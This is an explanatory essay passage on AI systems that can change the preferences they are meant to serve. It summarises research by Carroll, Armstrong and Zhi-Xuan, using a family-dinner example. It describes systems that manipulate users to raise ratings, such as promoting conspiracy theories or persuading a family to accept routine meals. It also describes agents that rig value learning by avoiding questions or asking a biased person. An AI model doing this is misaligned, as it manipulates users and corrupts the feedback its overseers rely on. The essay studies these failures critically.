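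Adding a memory to the state was enough to represent satiation, but adding θ to the state doesn't settle which θ to use to evaluate the result. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ that could arise. The family's case is ambiguous because alternating is best under its original taste, while lasagne every night is best under its new one.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first scores minus 100 points by his original judgement, but it turns him into a believer, who gives each later one 100 points, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a permanent, predictable change from one to the other. A system that maximises ratings as they come in, and plans far enough ahead, will cause the change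 if the best long-run average rating after it is higher than the best without it.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose for a person whose preferences can change:

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Can reward changing the person |
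| Final reward | Those the person ends with | Rewards any change that wins approval afterwards |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock them in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would probably have had without the system | Can't help the person improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
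| Myopic reward | Those of the present step, ignoring the future | Plans badly and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All that could arise, each of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The first three add up R_θ over the same events and differ only in whether they take θ from each moment, the end or the beginning. Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. In the family's case, five evenings of persuasion score 45 by the new taste, while five evenings of alternating score 42 by the original one, so persuasion scores higher even in a very short plan. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard training from human feedback, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

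Judging everything by the initial preferences would protect the family here, but it can fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still judges by his original preferences.

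Shortening the planning horizon isn't a reliable fix either. A system that considers only the next step has no incentive to spend five evenings persuading a family, but it does have an incentive to show clickbait, which gets attention now and loses trust later. A system that planned further ahead would take that loss into account.

ParetoUD requires that the system leave nobody worse off, judged by any of the preferences they might come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. If the family's own cooking would average 7 by either taste, the assistant may alternate the dishes, which averages 8.5 by both. But if the family would otherwise eat lasagne every night out of habit, that gets the highest possible score by the taste for routine. Any curry would lower that score, so the assistant may not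 cook one, even though the family is tired of lasagne now.

The mathematics can't show which changes in a person are acceptable. The numbers for the family could also describe a music teacher who helps a restless pupil learn to enjoy daily scales, and most people would approve of that. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers may have to choose between a system that does very little and one that relies on contested judgements about influence. They are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

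In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should set limits on it. They treat meta-preferences as constraints on what the system may do while it pursues a person's well-being. One constraint limits conflict between short-term wants and deeper commitments. Another limits how much the person, judging by the preferences they end up with, would regret the whole course of events. The persuaded family's case would meet this second constraint, so Kanwal and Tran have to rely mainly on a separate limit on manipulation, which requires a definition of manipulation.

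One way to judge a change in preference is by its cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on shifts in people's moral preferences, suggests that later answers should count if they are better considered, but perhaps not if people have stopped weighing all the information. By that standard, a family's new preference for routine should count for more if they tried it for a month and liked it than if remarks at dinner wore them down.

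### Systems that steer what they learn

An assistant that is still learning what the family wants can also influence the answer. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) illustrates this with an agent that considers two possible values equally likely to be right: baking cakes and causing deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which value is right.

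Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which are split equally between cake and death. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability. It gives each result half weight, so asking is worth ½ × ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ × 3 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

Judging each outcome by the values the agent will have by then raises the worth of asking to ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, which solves the problem as long as the answer is uncertain. But if the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5. An assistant that finds varied menus difficult and suspects the family wants them would have the same reason to avoid asking.

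Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action change the agent's expected belief about which values are correct:

E[P(u is correct) after action a] = P(u is correct) now.

This must also hold given any fact the agent might learn. An agent that expects to hear "cake" must therefore already believe that answer, so it gains nothing by not asking. Armstrong also describes an indifferent agent, which follows its old values until they change and its new ones afterwards, and has no incentive to cause or prevent the change.

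Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift what it expects to learn. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. A household assistant could similarly ask the one person who loves lasagne.

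Preventing such a shift on average isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to have the opposite goal. The chance that it will want white to win is still one half, but it will want its own side to lose, which is much easier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger condition, under which what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that it can't affect.

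A designer could approximate this by using the family's dinners from the year before the assistant arrived, much as Armstrong suggests in his earlier work on meta-preferences. The assistant can't influence those dinners, but they will become a poor guide as the children grow up. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that personal assistants tied to people's past preferences could hold back changes in their values. The assistant therefore needs new evidence, and the family can reduce the risk that it steers their answers by deciding in advance who answers the questions, when, and how the questions are worded.

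### Whether losing boredom would be a loss

Some people would welcome a life without boredom. *Utopic Nightmares*, an essay about a future with nearly complete control over nature and the mind, proposes removing boredom or letting people decide when to feel it. People already change how they feel, for example by avoiding company that makes them angry. Boredom was useful when it drove people to make discoveries, but it may not be worth the discomfort once there is little left to gain. *Book Review*, an article about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom also urges readers not to reflexively dismiss permanent bliss.

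A reply to the essay offers a toy theory of why the change would be wrong. Suppose a life goes well to the extent that many possible futures remain open, and call this V. Feelings guide people towards a higher V by the rule

feeling = change in V + c.

When V stops changing, only the constant c remains. In humans c seems to be negative, which is why a life that offers nothing new feels bad. Setting c to a large positive number would make people blissful without giving them any new possibilities. On this view, the edit would improve their feelings but not their well-being. Another part of the reply is that nobody should remove boredom before understanding what it does, and that contented people might stop growing.

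The essay's author agreed about waiting, but replied that further growth may eventually bring too little to be worth the lost pleasure. The toy theory assumes that V matters more than feeling happy, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that feeling happy is what makes a life go well. Other commenters thought the choice was unnecessary, because a rich enough world would keep people interested without changing them. One pointed out that mathematics alone has an endless supply of problems.

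The strongest argument for leaving boredom alone is that we are uncertain whether removing it would be a mistake, and people who have lost it may never want it back, even if it was. People who keep it can still decide to remove it later. This argument is weaker if people can switch boredom on and off, as the essay suggests. But even if people should be allowed to edit their own boredom, that doesn't justify an assistant quietly doing it to them because varied dinners are more work.

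### Values and roles in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong basic target because people construct them from values and reasons. A ranking of two dinners leaves out why someone prefers one. A more flexible utility function doesn't recover the reason, because an unrestricted function can fit any set of purchases. For example, it can explain someone buying ten apples and then two oranges by rewarding exactly that sequence.

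One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. People evaluate the options by separate standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then decide. For a family dinner, the standards might be taste, health, effort and novelty. Novelty may count for little on a school night and a lot on a birthday. If the family can't say whether a familiar favourite or a new dish is better, the assistant should offer both instead of inventing a ranking.

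Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a general assistant with standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on. Such an assistant admits uncertainty, leaves hard choices to the person, and lets their values develop without manipulating them. It still has to learn how quickly the family tires of lasagne so that it can cook well for them. Talking the family out of wanting variety would violate the standards, no matter how much it raised the ratings.

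Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss weakening a system's incentive to change people's preferences by giving it preferences that are complete only within a given context. An assistant might rank menus for a family that likes variety, and rank menus for one that likes routine, without ever comparing results across the two cases. It would then have no reason to turn one kind of family into the other. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

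The ideal of a good assistant is vague, and developers would probably teach it through human judgements of good assistance, which a system could also learn to influence. But the shortcut counts as a failure under this ideal, and it doesn't if the objective is the total of the family's ratings.

### People who like repetition

Commenters on *Utopic Nightmares* differed sharply over how much novelty matters. One considered a life that repeats a fixed set of states morally equivalent to death, and would refuse a device that gave the thrill of discovery without any discovery. The essay's author could imagine being content without new experiences. Kanwal and Tran cite research indicating that novelty matters more in adolescence, while older people increasingly prioritise emotional stability and close relationships.

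Suppose a teenager rates dinners as the family did at first, while her grandmother gives every lasagne 9 and every curry 3. Their average ratings per night would be:

| Menu | Teenager | Grandmother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne every night | 5.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Alternate lasagne and curry | 8.5 | 6.0 | 14.5 |
| Repeat lasagne, lasagne, curry | 7.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 |

Adding the ratings favours alternating, while putting the less satisfied person first favours two lasagnes for every curry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports using a weighted sum of people's ratings if everyone's preferences meet certain rationality conditions. They doubt that people meet those conditions. The grandmother's 9 may also not mean the same as the teenager's, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that comparing one person's ratings with another's needs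 its own moral justification.

Cooking two meals avoids most of the conflict. If the grandmother has lasagne every night while the teenager alternates, the total is 17.5. But if the assistant could persuade the teenager to stop minding repeats, lasagne for both would score 18 and take less work. The family therefore has to decide both how to divide the menu and which changes to its members' tastes the assistant may try to make.
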